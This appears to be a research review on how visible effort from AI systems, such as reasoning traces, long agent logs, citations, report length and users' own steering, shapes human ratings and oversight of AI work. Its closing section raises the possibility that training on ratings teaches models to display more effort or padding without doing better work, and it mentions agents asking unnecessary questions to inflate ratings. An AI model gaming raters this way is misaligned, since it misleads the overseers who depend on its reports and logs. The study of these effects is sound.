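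Chen, Gao and Liang argue that visible reasoning led people to neglect what they knew. Learning the personality score improved accuracy by 18.2 points for the group that saw only the spinner, but by 16.2 points with short reasoning and 15.0 with long reasoning. Some of that gap may exist because visible reasoning had already modestly improved accuracy before the personality scores appeared, leaving less room to improve. But agreement with the AI also fell less in the two groups that saw reasoning, as we would expect if they relied on the AI too much.

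### A thinking display without any reasoning

A chatbot can display "thinking" that contains no reasoning about the problem. In *Watching AI Think*, 234 people asked a chatbot for help with a habit and with a difficult feeling. Two of the three groups saw a thinking pane for five seconds before the advice appeared. The pane showed only the chatbot's aims, such as giving expert guidance based on evidence or providing a safe and supportive space. The researchers used the same instructions to generate the advice for every group.

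The expert pane raised people's ratings of the chatbot's understanding and trustworthiness from 61.7 to 71.6 on a scale from 0 to 100. The rating with the supportive pane was 65.4, not significantly higher than without a pane. Neither pane significantly changed how competent the chatbot seemed.

The pane contained no useful reasoning, so useful reasoning cannot explain the higher trust. Signs of expertise explain it at least as well as an impression of effort does. If seeing any thinking were enough, the supportive pane should have worked about as well as the expert one, but the direct comparison between them is too uncertain to show whether it did. A pane can also raise expectations that the answer doesn't meet. One participant liked the advice but found it shallow after the pane had suggested something more personal and empathetic.

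The group without a pane also had no five-second pause, so the pause could have contributed to the difference. The questions were about the chatbot, so a higher score does not mean that people thought its advice was more correct. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how users question AI answers, makes a related distinction between trust, an attitude, and reliance, a choice about what to do. The thinking pane affected trust, while the hiring experiment measured reliance.

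### What empty explanations do

An explanation that explains nothing is the most direct test of whether the presence of an explanation is enough to make an answer seem more correct. Researchers call this a placebic explanation, after the placebo pill. An example is "The system chose this answer because its analysis identified it as the best option." The idea comes from a 1978 paper by the psychologists Langer, Blank and Chanowitz on how people respond to one another without much thought. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) cites that paper and a partial replication from 1985.

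The results for AI are mixed. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reviews several experiments, most of them with systems that recommend or classify things. In one, placebic explanations changed people's trust in a system that recommended healthy choices as much as real explanations did. In another, placebic explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier compared with no explanation. But the content of explanations mattered in a study by Nourani and colleagues, where people given meaningful explanations for an image-recognition system differed in confidence from people given meaningless ones.

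*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) tested text classifiers of very different accuracy, with meaningful explanations, random ones or none. Explanations did not raise self-reported trust in any classifier, and they lowered it for the most accurate one. By contrast, *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) found that people trusted a system more once it gave explanations, whether as rules, pictures or ordinary language. All of those explanations had real content, however, so the study cannot separate the effect of having an explanation from the effect of its content.

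In one experiment in the review, Lee and colleagues looked at how people judged decisions to remove content from an online platform. Placebic (empty) explanations made human moderators seem less biased, but not AI moderators. A plausible reason is that people take even an empty explanation as a sign that a person stopped to think, but may not draw that conclusion about software. If so, an empty reasoning trace would help an AI less than a similar note would help a human worker.

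Comparison may also make people more attentive to content. In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024), people trusted language model answers about equally whatever kind of explanation came with them. When they ranked several answers side by side, they trusted answers with explanations more, but false explanations reduced their trust. A model could therefore lose preference votes if its trace is full of visible mistakes, though a missing step might not have that effect, since most of Park and colleagues' readers failed to notice one.

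Sources, like visible reasoning, can both inform and persuade readers. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites experiments in which access to sources helped people identify wrong answers, and others in which citations raised trust even though they gave the answer little support. Readers have to open a source to get evidence from it, but just noticing a citation can make them more confident in the answer. The same is probably true of a long reasoning trace, which few people will read to the end.

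## Do many tool calls and long outputs make an agent's work seem better?

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published an experiment testing whether many tool calls and long outputs make an AI agent's work seem better, although the research is scattered enough that one may exist. Such an experiment could show people the same piece of work with a short log, a long log or no log. It could also pad an agent's report while keeping the useful content the same. The nearest evidence is mixed. In studies of votes on chatbot answers, people tend to prefer longer answers and answers with more citations, but the studies did not randomize either. Many office workers, however, report losing time to polished AI documents that leave them most of the work.

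### The missing experiment

Suppose researchers show the one-line tax fix to three groups of shop owners. One group sees no log, one sees a log of 5 steps and one sees a log of 40. The 5-step log covers only the necessary work of finding the tax calculation, changing the line and running the tests. The 40-step log adds 35 steps that reopen files or repeat searches. These extra steps need to add nothing useful, because real long logs often include extra tests, and a rater who gives credit for extra tests may be reasoning well.

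In Buell and Norton's travel-site experiments, showing the search helped but the number of sites searched had no detectable effect. If R(x, n) is the average rating of output x with a log of n steps, the same pattern for agents would be

R(x, 5) − R(x, 0) > R(x, 40) − R(x, 5).

In other words, showing a log would help more than making it longer. This prediction is untested for agents, and the small travel-site test is a weak basis for it. Users are also more likely to notice the length of an agent's log than the number of sites searched, because they have to scroll through the log. A long log might therefore give a stronger impression of effort than a large number of sites did, or a stronger impression of clumsiness.

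### What people do with an agent's log

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant studies of agent logs. All three studies examined Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser for its user and displays its plan, every action, summaries of groups of actions and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

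In the first study, people gave the agent several jobs and checked the results. Many found the log wordy and repetitive, and they missed errors that changed the answer. One job was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve completed attempts were wrong. In six cases the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. Another participant, who was ordering a pizza with side dishes, read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, although the cart contained only two.

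In the second study, participants judged whether the agent's answers to finished tasks were correct. The researchers showed them one of three summaries in place of the long log, which was still available. Participants recognized 39% of the wrong answers as wrong when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% when they saw a written justification linked to screenshots, and 65% when they saw a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so some errors may have been easier to spot, and each percentage is based on only 23 judgments.

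The participants' explanations are more informative than these percentages. Half of the participants accepted at least one wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that they might have followed a similar process themselves. This is a judgment about the agent's method, which can look as sensible in a short log as in a long one. People may therefore be impressed by an agent's steps without counting them or thinking about effort.

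The third study compared the original log with a new display that added the checklist, highlighted the relevant evidence and linked each requirement to its evidence. With each display, participants judged two right answers and two wrong ones. The published averages imply the following counts.

| Measure | Original log | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
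| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

People accepted just as many wrong answers with the new display, but they were more confident in them. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks beside completed requirements contributed, since some were mistaken. The size of the increase in confidence is very uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to very large. The new display also changed the kind of information people saw and how they could move through it, so the study does not show the effect of a longer log alone.

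Visible checks can also raise trust even when people hardly look at them. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) followed biologists who analyzed their data with an agent, whose work came with checks by an AI reviewer. In 18 events involving these checks, the biologists glanced at them 13 times and inspected them closely only 4 times. They still rated the checks 3.11 on average for increasing their trust, compared with 3.62 for the agent's code and 3.90 for its plain-language explanations. Nine people rated the checks, although only seven reported seeing them.

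Trusting an unread check can be reasonable if the reviewer catches many errors, as with the passing tests in the shop owner's log. But people who don't read the checks can't tell a useful one from an empty one. Software developers may be in a similar position with long logs. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with 17 developers who said they oversaw agents with spot checks and rules of thumb instead of full review.

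Some displays raise trust because users can interact with them. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), participants trusted a spreadsheet agent called PISTA more than a baseline agent. PISTA showed its work one step at a time and let participants ask questions about each step. The researchers attribute the trust to this interaction, so the result is weak evidence that just watching a log would raise trust.

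### Citations as visible work

When an AI system searches the web, the citations in its answer are signs of that work. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people prefer answers with more citations, using blind preference votes on language models with web search. These systems are closer to agents than ordinary chatbots because they use a tool, but they answer questions rather than carry out long jobs. Between March 18 and May 8, 2025, 11,650 users in 136 countries held about 24,000 conversations with 13 models and cast about 12,000 votes.

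The researchers added features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry model, replacing the difference in scores, s_A − s_B, with

s_A − s_B + β × d.

Here d is the difference between the two answers in some feature, such as the number of citations, and β is how strongly that feature is associated with winning. The differences are normalized so that the features are easier to compare. For the number of citations, β was 0.209, so an answer one normalized unit ahead would win about 55% of the votes against an otherwise equal rival.

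Miroyan and colleagues then checked whether the citations supported the answers. For about 800 conversations, they used a language model to split each answer into claims and label the web page cited for each claim as supporting it, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. Voters favored answers with more irrelevant citations almost as much as answers with more supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). Contradicting citations had no significant effect, either because voters gave them no credit or because there were too few to detect an effect.

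The researchers conclude that the mere presence of citations may influence users, but they describe their analysis as "purely correlational". Answers with many irrelevant citations may have won for other reasons. For example, they may have made more claims, and voters may have liked the extra content. Some citations labeled "irrelevant" also led to pages on a related subject, or to pages from which the model had drawn an inference that went slightly beyond the text. A reader could find such a claim useful and correct even though the page did not establish it. And if the labeling model mistook some supporting pages for irrelevant ones, the two coefficients would look more alike than they should.

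Web searches can also improve an answer without leaving any visible sign of work. Miroyan and colleagues entered Gemini 2.5 Pro in the ordinary chat arena both with and without web search, and hid the inline citations. Across 544 comparisons, voters had no clear overall preference, but when the question called for a specific fact, they preferred the version that had searched. Voters couldn't see the citations, so they probably preferred it because the searches produced better answers. A site that removed all credit for tool calls would therefore remove some that the agent had earned.

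A randomized experiment gives better evidence that citations themselves affect trust. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The answers were at most three sentences long and came with zero, one or five citations. For some participants the citations were search results related to the answer, and for others they were random links from earlier participants' questions.

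People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but they trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. This resembles the prediction for agent logs that visible work matters regardless of its amount. The roughly 3,000 ratings are weaker evidence than the same number of independent ratings would be, because each person gave about ten and some people are more trusting than others. Answers with citations also took slightly longer because the system had to run a search, and this delay may have contributed to the higher trust.

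Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust, though less than valid ones did. When people checked a random citation by hovering over it to see the web address, however, their average trust was 7.55, no higher than the 7.73 for answers without citations. This suggests that a bad citation adds little trust for people who look at it. It does not show that checking lowered their trust, because people who check a source may already doubt the answer. Participants checked the citations on fewer than 10% of the answers that had any.

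That low rate may explain why voters in *Search Arena* favored irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones, since someone who never opens a source has little chance of telling the two apart.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether more citations help, perhaps partly because people judged the answers in different ways. Each of Ding and colleagues' participants always saw the same number of citations, so they had nothing to compare it with. Voters in *Search Arena* saw two answers side by side, where ten citations next to three might look impressive. The hours in Kruger and colleagues' painting experiment were similarly easy to compare. If so, a 40-step log might not improve a user's rating of an agent judged alone, but might improve it when a 5-step log appears beside it. A simpler possibility is that answers with more citations in *Search Arena* also had better content.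 Ding and colleagues ruled this out in their own experiment by assigning citation counts at random.

### Four reasons a longer answer might win

Length has a strong association with votes on compar:IA. In the votes they used to study slow answers, Chen and colleagues found that an answer one log unit longer than its rival won 13.9 percentage points more often, with a margin of error of less than one point. One log unit means about 2.7 times as much text. If the relationship holds for smaller differences, an answer twice as long as its rival would gain

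13.9 × ln 2 ≈ 9.6 points.

*Search Arena* found the same tendency, with a coefficient of 0.334 for length, which was larger than its coefficient for citations.

The small margin of error shows that the association is real, but not that adding text to an answer would make it win. Chen and colleagues controlled for which two models were competing, but they did not experimentally vary the length of the answers. A model may write more when it knows more about the subject, and some very short answers are refusals or failed attempts, which would lose votes even if voters did not care about length.

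The association has at least four possible explanations. The table applies them to the slow agent's three-page report on its tax fix, assuming a rater judges the whole report and not only the changed line.

| Explanation | What the rater likes about the report | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| More information | It lists the orders that the bug affected | Replace the list with filler of the same length |
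| Apparent coverage | It has a heading for every part of the shop's software, so nothing seems to be missing | Keep the headings but put only repetition under them |
| Apparent effort | It looks like the product of a lot of work | Keep the report the same and change only how much work the rater believes it took |
| Formatting | Lists and spacing make the main points easy to find | Show the same words as plain paragraphs |

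Extra information improves a report if the reader needs it, and formatting can improve a report by making it easier to use. Padding can make a report seem to cover more and to have taken more effort without making it better. These two impressions are easy to confuse. A rater might think that a long report covers everything and still believe that the agent wrote it in two seconds without difficulty. The rater would then be inferring completeness from length, without using the effort heuristic.

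The vote data are only weak evidence of which explanation matters most. In *Search Arena*, the coefficient for length was 0.156 when the question called for a specific fact, less than half the coefficient for all questions. This fits the information explanation, because someone who asks when a museum opens has little use for extra detail. But it also fits the effort explanation if people think a simple question deserves little effort.

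Evidence about formatting is limited. *Search Arena* randomly showed citations in either a standard style or each company's own style, and the style made no significant difference to the votes. On requests to summarize or rewrite text, voters leaned toward the version of Gemini that did not search, though the preference was not statistically significant. Miroyan and colleagues suspect that headings and lists contributed, because that version often gave more structured answers. Some rankings control statistically for length, which can reduce the advantage of long answers but does not show which of the four explanations was responsible for it.

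Length may also affect judgments of agents and chatbots to different degrees. A chatbot's answer is usually the whole product, while a coding agent delivers changed files and writes a report about them. A user who can run the program can judge the work without relying on the report. The shop owner cannot judge the code and may be more easily impressed by a three-page report. The compar:IA votes cannot be used to measure that difference because they concern chatbot answers.

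### When bulk leaves the work to someone else

Some evidence from offices suggests the opposite. In 2025, Niederhoffer and colleagues popularized the word "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks good but lacks the substance needed to move a task forward. An example would be a ten-page market analysis with clear headings and confident prose but no recommendation about which market to enter. The recipient has to read it, discover the gap and then do the analysis.

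*AI Workslop* (De Fine Licht, 2026) describes Liebscher and colleagues' representative survey of full-time desk workers in the United States. 37.6% of respondents said they had received AI-generated work in the past month that they considered low-effort, low-quality or unhelpful. They estimated that they lost about 3.3 hours a month to it, mostly in reading, evaluating and reworking it. Of all respondents, 52.5% admitted sending such work at least once.

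These figures measure reported time, not the effect of length on ratings. The survey asked about work that people already considered poor, so it could not show whether they would have liked the same content more in a shorter document. It also missed any work with little substance that recipients mistook for good work. If length and polish often raise ratings, the survey was least likely to capture the cases where they did.

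De Fine Licht argues that language models can easily produce the features people normally use to recognize adequate work, such as fluent prose, the right terminology and a familiar structure. These features used to take a person some time to produce. A reader who knows that models can produce them easily may stop treating a long document as a sign of effort, and may even conclude that the sender avoided the work. In that last case, the k used earlier for inflation would be negative, because more text would lower the reader's estimate of effort.

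He also warns that this conclusion can be unfair, because workslop can come from someone who worked hard but lacked the time, training or knowledge to improve the AI's output. People may be angry at a colleague for being lazy when the colleague had an impossible deadline.

This resentment may not carry over to agents that people use directly. A manager can feel cheated by a hollow report because the employee was supposed to think about it. A programmer who gives a job to an agent has no colleague to accuse of passing on the work, but still has to read and check the result. De Fine Licht cites a study by Baltes and colleagues of how software developers talk about AI-generated contributions. Developers often complained that code now took little effort to generate but a lot to review.

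### Scoring the work and having to use it

A rater may favor bulk that a colleague dislikes because they pay different prices for it. For someone who uses the work, a rough formula is

net value = benefit of the useful content − cost of finding and checking it.

Suppose two reports contain the same finding, one in a single page and the other in ten. A rater with many reports to score skims each for one minute and may score the long one higher because its headings and tables suggest greater care. A colleague who must act on the finding spends two minutes on each page, so the long report takes 20 minutes to read instead of 2.

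The difference can also favor the longer report. If the extra pages explain how to repeat the analysis next year, the colleague may value them highly while the skimming rater never notices them. So raters who don't have to use what they are scoring are likely to misjudge the value of length in either direction.

A colleague also learns more about the quality of the work after the rater has finished. The shop's owner will find out whether the tax totals are right when the shop closes its books at the end of the month. A rater who scored the agent's report on the day it arrived had only the report and the log. Someone who has already used the work has less need to rely on the report and the log, and more reason to remember the time spent checking.

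People who have to use the work may still not judge it carefully. Several of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants said they would check answers less thoroughly in daily life than in the study, especially when little was at stake. In the aquarium task, one participant noticed that the agent was not using the official website and said this defeated the purpose, but decided to trust the answer anyway.

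## Do people overrate AI work into which they have put effort themselves?

People probably do overrate AI work they have put effort into, at least to some extent, but the evidence is indirect. In experiments with storage boxes, folded paper and toys, people valued their own creations more than outsiders did, or more than identical objects they hadn't made. People also feel more ownership of an AI-written story when they have written a longer prompt for it. But those experiments did not ask outsiders to rate the same stories, so they cannot show that people overrated their own. The idea that steering an AI agent raises a user's rating of its work is an inference from these two lines of research.

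### What people paid for boxes, paper cranes and Lego

Norton and colleagues tested the IKEA effect with real purchases. In their first experiment, 52 people at a university either assembled a plain black IKEA storage box or inspected an assembled one. They then bid for the box, and the researchers drew a price at random. Anyone who had bid at least that much bought the box at that price. This procedure encourages honest bids, because a bid affects whether people buy the box but not what they pay. Someone who thinks the box is worth 50 cents but bids 80 might have to buy it for 70.

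Builders bid an average of 78 cents for the box, while people who had only inspected it bid 48 cents. Builders also liked the box more, rating it 3.81 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.50. Nobody could adapt the box to their taste, so a better fit cannot explain the differences.

In the second experiment, participants folded a paper frog or crane. They bid 23 cents on average for their own work, while outsiders bid 5 cents for the same frogs and cranes. Another group bid 27 cents for ones made by experienced folders. The makers valued their amateur work almost as highly as outsiders valued expert work.

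A maker might bid more for a paper crane to keep it as a souvenir, which would not be an error of judgment. To check this, Norton and colleagues asked another 14 students to fold cranes, bid for them and guess what the average student would bid. They bid 19 cents and guessed that others would bid 21, about four times what outsiders had bid in the main experiment. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that makers also misjudge how good their work looks to other people. That mistake matters more for AI ratings than fondness does, because raters usually judge how good an output is, not whether they would like to keep it.

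In the third experiment, 118 students each received a Lego set of 10 to 12 pieces. Some got a finished model, some built the model, and some built it and took it apart. They worked in pairs and bid on both their own set and their partner's, with each set going to the higher bidder.

| What participants did | Bid for own set | Bid for partner's set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received a finished model | $0.32 | $0.26 | $0.06 |
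| Built the model | $0.84 | $0.42 | $0.42 |
| Built it, then took it apart | $0.43 | $0.29 | $0.14 |

Only the builders bid significantly more for their own set than for their partner's. People who took their models apart had handled the pieces for longer than the builders, so time spent handling the pieces cannot by itself explain the builders' higher bids. But the test of whether this difference depended on what people had done was only just significant, so the exact amounts are uncertain.

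In the last experiment, people who finished a storage box bid $1.46 for it, while people who had to stop before the final two steps bid $0.59. Norton and colleagues conclude that labor adds value only when it succeeds. The unfinished boxes are weak evidence for this, because an unfinished box is a worse product and no outsiders bid on either version. The Lego comparison is fairer, because people who took their models apart were apparently choosing between two sets that were both in pieces.

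### How large is the effect?

*When labor leads to persuasion* (Pelled, 2023) combined 45 studies of how people's own effort affects the value they place on a product. Effort raised that value by an average of 0.57 standard deviations. If valuations follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen maker would value the product more than a randomly chosen non-maker about 66% of the time, compared with 50% if effort had no effect.

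The true figure is probably lower. Several tests suggested that studies with weak results were missing from the published research, and a standard correction for this reduced the average to 0.38, or about 61% of the time. The corrected effect was still clearly different from zero.

A better fit with people's preferences is probably not the main explanation for the effect. Many of the studies let people customize a product, for example by choosing the pattern on a T-shirt, which could give them a good reason to prefer it to someone else's. But the average effect was almost the same in studies with customization (0.58) and without it (0.56).

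### Why do people value what they make?

One explanation is effort justification, in which people value a product because they need to justify the work they put into it. In a 1959 experiment, Aronson and Mills had women go through an embarrassing initiation before joining a discussion group, and those with the most severe initiation rated the group most highly. If this explanation is right, more work should lead to a higher valuation.

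Marsh, Kanngiesser and Hood (2018), in *When and how does labour lead to love?*, tested whether children value an object more after working on it. In the study, 128 children aged five and six each stuck either five or ten pieces onto a foam monster, then divided ten gold coins between pairs of toys to show each toy's worth. The children raised the value of their own monster by about one coin but valued an identical monster about the same as before. Those who had attached ten pieces did not value their monster more than those who had attached five. This counts against effort justification, but the task was fun, and five extra pieces may not have felt like extra effort.

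A second explanation is psychological ownership, the feeling that something is one's own whether or not one legally owns it. Sarstedt, Neubert and Barth (2017), in *The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication*, reproduced the higher willingness to pay and identified psychological ownership as a mechanism. Pelled also found that the IKEA effect was larger in studies where labor increased feelings of ownership more.

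Both findings are correlations, so an absorbing task could separately increase feelings of ownership and the value of the product. When Marsh and colleagues told another 64 children that their monsters would stay on the museum wall, the children still valued them about one coin more than identical ones. People can evidently overvalue a product without expecting to keep it. But a child can feel that a monster on the wall is "mine", so this result doesn't rule out psychological ownership.

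The third explanation is that finishing a product makes people feel competent. Marsh and colleagues cite *Bolstering and Restoring Feelings of Competence via the IKEA Effect* (Mochon, Norton and Ariely, 2012) as evidence that feelings of competence statistically accounted for how much people would pay for what they had built. This fits the low bids for dismantled Lego, since people who have undone their work have less to be proud of. In Pelled's analysis, the IKEA effect was not reliably larger in studies where labor had improved people's view of themselves more, but only four studies had measured this.

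Marsh and colleagues suggest a fourth possibility, that a creation becomes part of its maker's self-image. They found the effect in five- and six-year-olds but not clearly in three- and four-year-olds, and they connect this to the age when children develop a more mature idea of themselves. This is still a proposal, because they did not measure or vary the children's self-image.

For AI work, the explanations make different predictions. If people are justifying their effort, a user should overrate an agent's work most after a long, tiring session. If they need to feel ownership, they should overrate it most when they recognize their own ideas in the result. If they need to feel competent, a user who gives one clever correction could value the result more than one who spends an hour approving routine steps.

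### Longer prompts and a stronger feeling of ownership

Joshi and Vogel (2024), in *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, studied how much people feel that AI-written stories belong to them. In their first experiment, 31 people each produced four stories about sets of three nouns, such as a boy, a boat and a cat, with a target length of 150 to 200 words. They wrote one story themselves and used prompts of different lengths to generate the other three with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model.

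Joshi and Vogel asked participants to rate their personal ownership, responsibility, personal connection and emotional connection from 1 to 7, and averaged the answers into one ownership score. They also asked about effort, and used software to measure how close each story was in meaning to what the participant had typed.

| What participants wrote | Ownership (1–7) | Effort (1–7) | Similarity to the final story (0–1) |
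|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt of 3 words | 1.80 | 1.39 | 0.27 |
| A prompt of 50–100 words | 3.90 | 3.39 | 0.43 |
| A prompt of 150–200 words | 4.57 | 3.94 | 0.59 |
| The whole story, without AI | 6.29 | 4.35 | 1 (same text) |

People's sense of ownership rose with each increase in how much they wrote, but effort can explain only part of this. People reported about as much effort for the longest prompts as for writing the story themselves, but their ownership score was 1.7 points lower with the prompts. The obvious remaining difference is that the AI had replaced their words with its own. Ownership also correlated more strongly with how similar the story was to the prompt (0.75) than with the time spent writing (0.45).

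A second experiment, with 34 new participants, tested even longer prompts. Ownership was 4.69 when people had to write at least 150 words, 4.70 for at least 175 and 4.54 for at least 200, compared with 6.19 for stories they wrote without AI. The extra words did not make the story significantly more similar to the prompt, which may be why they did not increase ownership.

These experiments do not show that people overrated the stories. Longer prompts also changed the stories, so the ownership scores do not compare reactions to the same text. Participants also said how well they thought they had performed, and Joshi and Vogel report no meaningful trend in those answers. If greater ownership strongly inflated people's opinions of their work, we might expect some sign of it in those answers, although they concern success at the task rather than the quality of the story.

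Other research suggests that the AI's share of the work matters too. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (Joshi and Vogel, 2025) describes an experiment in which AI suggestions reduced writers' feelings of ownership, and whole paragraphs reduced them more than single sentences. The paper also cites Lehmann and colleagues, who found that people felt more ownership when they accepted suggestions by hand than when the software inserted them automatically. It also mentions that writers felt less ownership of their poems when they used a tool that suggested metaphors, especially when the suggestions were very good.

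People may value an AI's help even when they feel little ownership of the result. Li and colleagues, also cited by Joshi and Vogel, found that participants felt less ownership when the AI was the main writer but were willing to give up some of their pay for its help. This is another reason not to treat an ownership score as a rating of the product.

### The user who steers and the outsider who sees the result

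Suppose an agent builds a returns page for the web shop. One programmer steers it for an hour, choosing the layout, correcting the refund rule and approving changes. A second programmer sees only the finished page. If the IKEA effect applies to this kind of work, the first programmer should rate the page higher than the second does.

The programmers' ratings could also differ for good reasons. The first programmer knows what the shop asked for and may have shaped the page to suit. The first programmer has also seen the agent make mistakes and may know about a flaw that the second would miss. A gap between their ratings would therefore reflect differences in taste and knowledge as well as the effect of labor. The paper cranes gave a cleaner comparison because the makers followed fixed instructions and the cranes had no practical use.

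It is also uncertain how much of the IKEA effect remains when a partner does part of the work. Norton and colleagues suspected that sharing the work would weaken it. Marsh, Gil and Kanngiesser (2022) tested this in *The Influence of Collaboration and Culture on the IKEA Effect* with 128 British and Indian children, who built monsters alone or in pairs. The children valued the monsters they had built more than identical ones, and the effect was not significantly smaller when they had worked together. However, a user and an agent share the work less equally. Each child who collaborated received half of the pieces, while an agent might write thousands of lines of code in response to five corrections.

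Now suppose that an interactive agent I asks its user for decisions throughout the job, and an autonomous agent A works alone until it has finished. Let q be the rating that each result deserves and s the amount added by the user's own labor. The difference between the two ratings is

R(I) − R(A) = [q(I) − q(A)] + [s(I) − s(A)].

If both agents produce equally good pages, the first bracket is zero. If steering adds 0.3 points for agent I and agent A can't be steered, users would rate agent I, which involved them more, 0.3 points higher. Outsiders who see only the finished pages would rate both agents the same, because s is zero for both. This is an inference, and the 0.3 is only an illustration.

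The closest evidence on autonomous agents comes from products that a machine makes almost entirely by itself. Pelled examined seven studies of 3D-printed objects, in which the participant did little more than press a button. The average effect was 0.34, and the range of plausible values just included zero. In the other studies it was 0.61, though the difference between the two sets of studies could be due to chance. Similarly, the stories generated from three-word prompts in Joshi and Vogel's work had an average ownership score of 1.80, not far above the minimum of 1. The IKEA effect would probably raise people's ratings of a fully autonomous agent's work little or not at all.

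The penalty for AI work cancels out when people compare two AI systems, but the boost from their own effort would cancel out only if both systems required the same effort from them. A typical blind preference vote meets that condition because both models receive the same request from the same visitor. The boost is more likely to distort the comparison when each user works with one agent and then judges it, as in Arena's ranking of general-purpose agents.

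Developers could increase the gain by changing the interface without improving the agent. In Joshi and Vogel's third experiment, with 156 people, some participants had to hold down the submit button for up to 20 seconds unless they wrote a longer prompt. They wrote about 77 words on average, compared with 35 for people who had an ordinary button. A small design choice can therefore change how much work users do, although the experiment focused on prompt length and does not show that the extra words increased ownership. An agent that asks several unnecessary questions might also make users do more work.

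Agents that ask questions can also produce better work. A question about the refund rule could prevent a serious mistake, and someone who approves each step may catch errors that an outsider would miss. People's extra trust in the interactive spreadsheet agent PISTA fits the IKEA effect, but it may have come from a better understanding of what the agent had done.

Users may also mark down an agent that needs their help. The IKEA effect concerns the product, and a programmer can be proud of the returns page while thinking that the agent was slow to understand the refund rule. Effort might therefore raise ratings of the page without raising ratings of the agent. An hour of correcting mistakes is also less pleasant than folding a paper crane. If the page still doesn't work, the programmer has lost that hour, and Norton and colleagues' results suggest that the labor would add little or no value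 to the page.

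## Is visible effort a fair sign of quality, and does training on ratings keep it one?

Visible effort is a fair sign of an AI's quality only in some comparisons. A model that reasons before it answers often does better than the same model answering at once, but when a model tries the same question many times, its longest attempts are more often wrong. Training on ratings could make effort a worse sign, because a model may learn to display more of it without doing better work. Several studies found that answers grew longer during such training, but none of them measured displays of effort separately from length. Almost all of this evidence comes from models answering questions, not from agents doing long jobs.

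### How much should a rater rely on effort?

A rater who sees both a piece of work and signs of effort has two imperfect sources of information about its quality. Statistics has a standard way to combine them. Suppose that quality varies around an average of zero with a variance of 1 (variance is the square of the standard deviation). The rater's own reading of the work equals its true quality plus a random error with variance s, which is small when the work is easy to check. The rater believes that the effort cue also equals the true quality plus an error, with a variance of 1. If everything follows bell curves and the two errors are unrelated, the best estimate of quality is

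estimate = (reading / s + effort) / (1 + 1/s + 1).

The first 1 in the denominator stands for what the rater knew beforehand, which is that most work is close to average. The weight on effort is therefore

1 / (2 + 1/s).

For a programmer who can read and run the tax fix, s might be 0.25, which gives effort a weight of 0.17. For the shop owner who does not read code, s might be 4, and the weight rises to 0.44. A sensible rater relies more on effort when the work is hard to judge, so the fact that Kruger and colleagues' participants did this when the picture of the armor was blurred doesn't prove they were biased.

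Giving weight to effort becomes a mistake if the rater is wrong about what effort indicates. If effort is in fact unrelated to quality, one extra unit of displayed effort still raises the owner's estimate by 0.44, although the fix is no better. The table shows how this affects accuracy, measured by the average squared error of the estimate (lower is better).

| | Easy to check (s = 0.25) | Hard to check (s = 4) |
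|---|---|---|
| Weight on the rater's own reading | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Weight on effort | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Error if effort is as informative as the rater believes | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Error if the rater ignores effort | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Error if the rater uses effort but it is uninformative | 0.28 | 1.23 |

A mistaken belief about effort does little harm when the work is easy to check. If the work is hard to check, the owner would be more accurate rating every fix as average, which gives an error of 1, than relying on an uninformative cue.

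These numbers are only an example, and they assume the owner strongly believes that effort tracks quality. An error variance of 1 implies a correlation of about 0.7 between the two. If the true correlation were 0.3, the owner should give effort a weight of only about 0.07. Whether it is reasonable for raters to rely on effort therefore depends on how closely it tracks quality in AI work.

### Thinking usually helps

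Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, tested the value of thinking on simulated laboratory decisions. Claude Haiku 5.5 read noisy measurements of a sample and had to accept the sample, reject it or ask to continue working on it. There was no time left to continue, which the model had to work out from the schedule. The researchers could calculate the best action exactly, and the model chose it in 668 of 1,200 cases with thinking turned on, compared with 74 without thinking.

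That gap exaggerates the benefit of thinking. In 767 cases, the model without thinking asked to continue when it should have rejected the sample. This counted as the wrong action but made almost no difference, because the sample did not pass either way. Excluding such cases, the model made 359 consequential errors without thinking and 91 with it. The researchers' main measure was regret, the expected value lost by not choosing the best action, and thinking lowered it from 0.268 to 0.057.

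Much of that improvement came from detecting that no time was left. But thinking also helped in a separate set of 1,200 cases where the model could only accept or reject the sample. Assuming every answer arrived in time, the average answer with thinking was worth 0.16 more than automatically rejecting the sample, compared with 0.05 more without thinking.

Barazandeh and colleagues detected no further benefit from raising the effort setting from low to medium or high. Regret barely changed, although the slowest 1% of answers took at least 14.2 seconds at high effort instead of 8.6. They detected no benefit from any thinking in a second model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose answers without thinking were already about as good as Haiku's with it. A rater comparing Sonnet without thinking to Haiku with thinking would therefore be wrong to assume that Haiku's answer was better because it thought first.

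### The longest attempts are often the wrong ones

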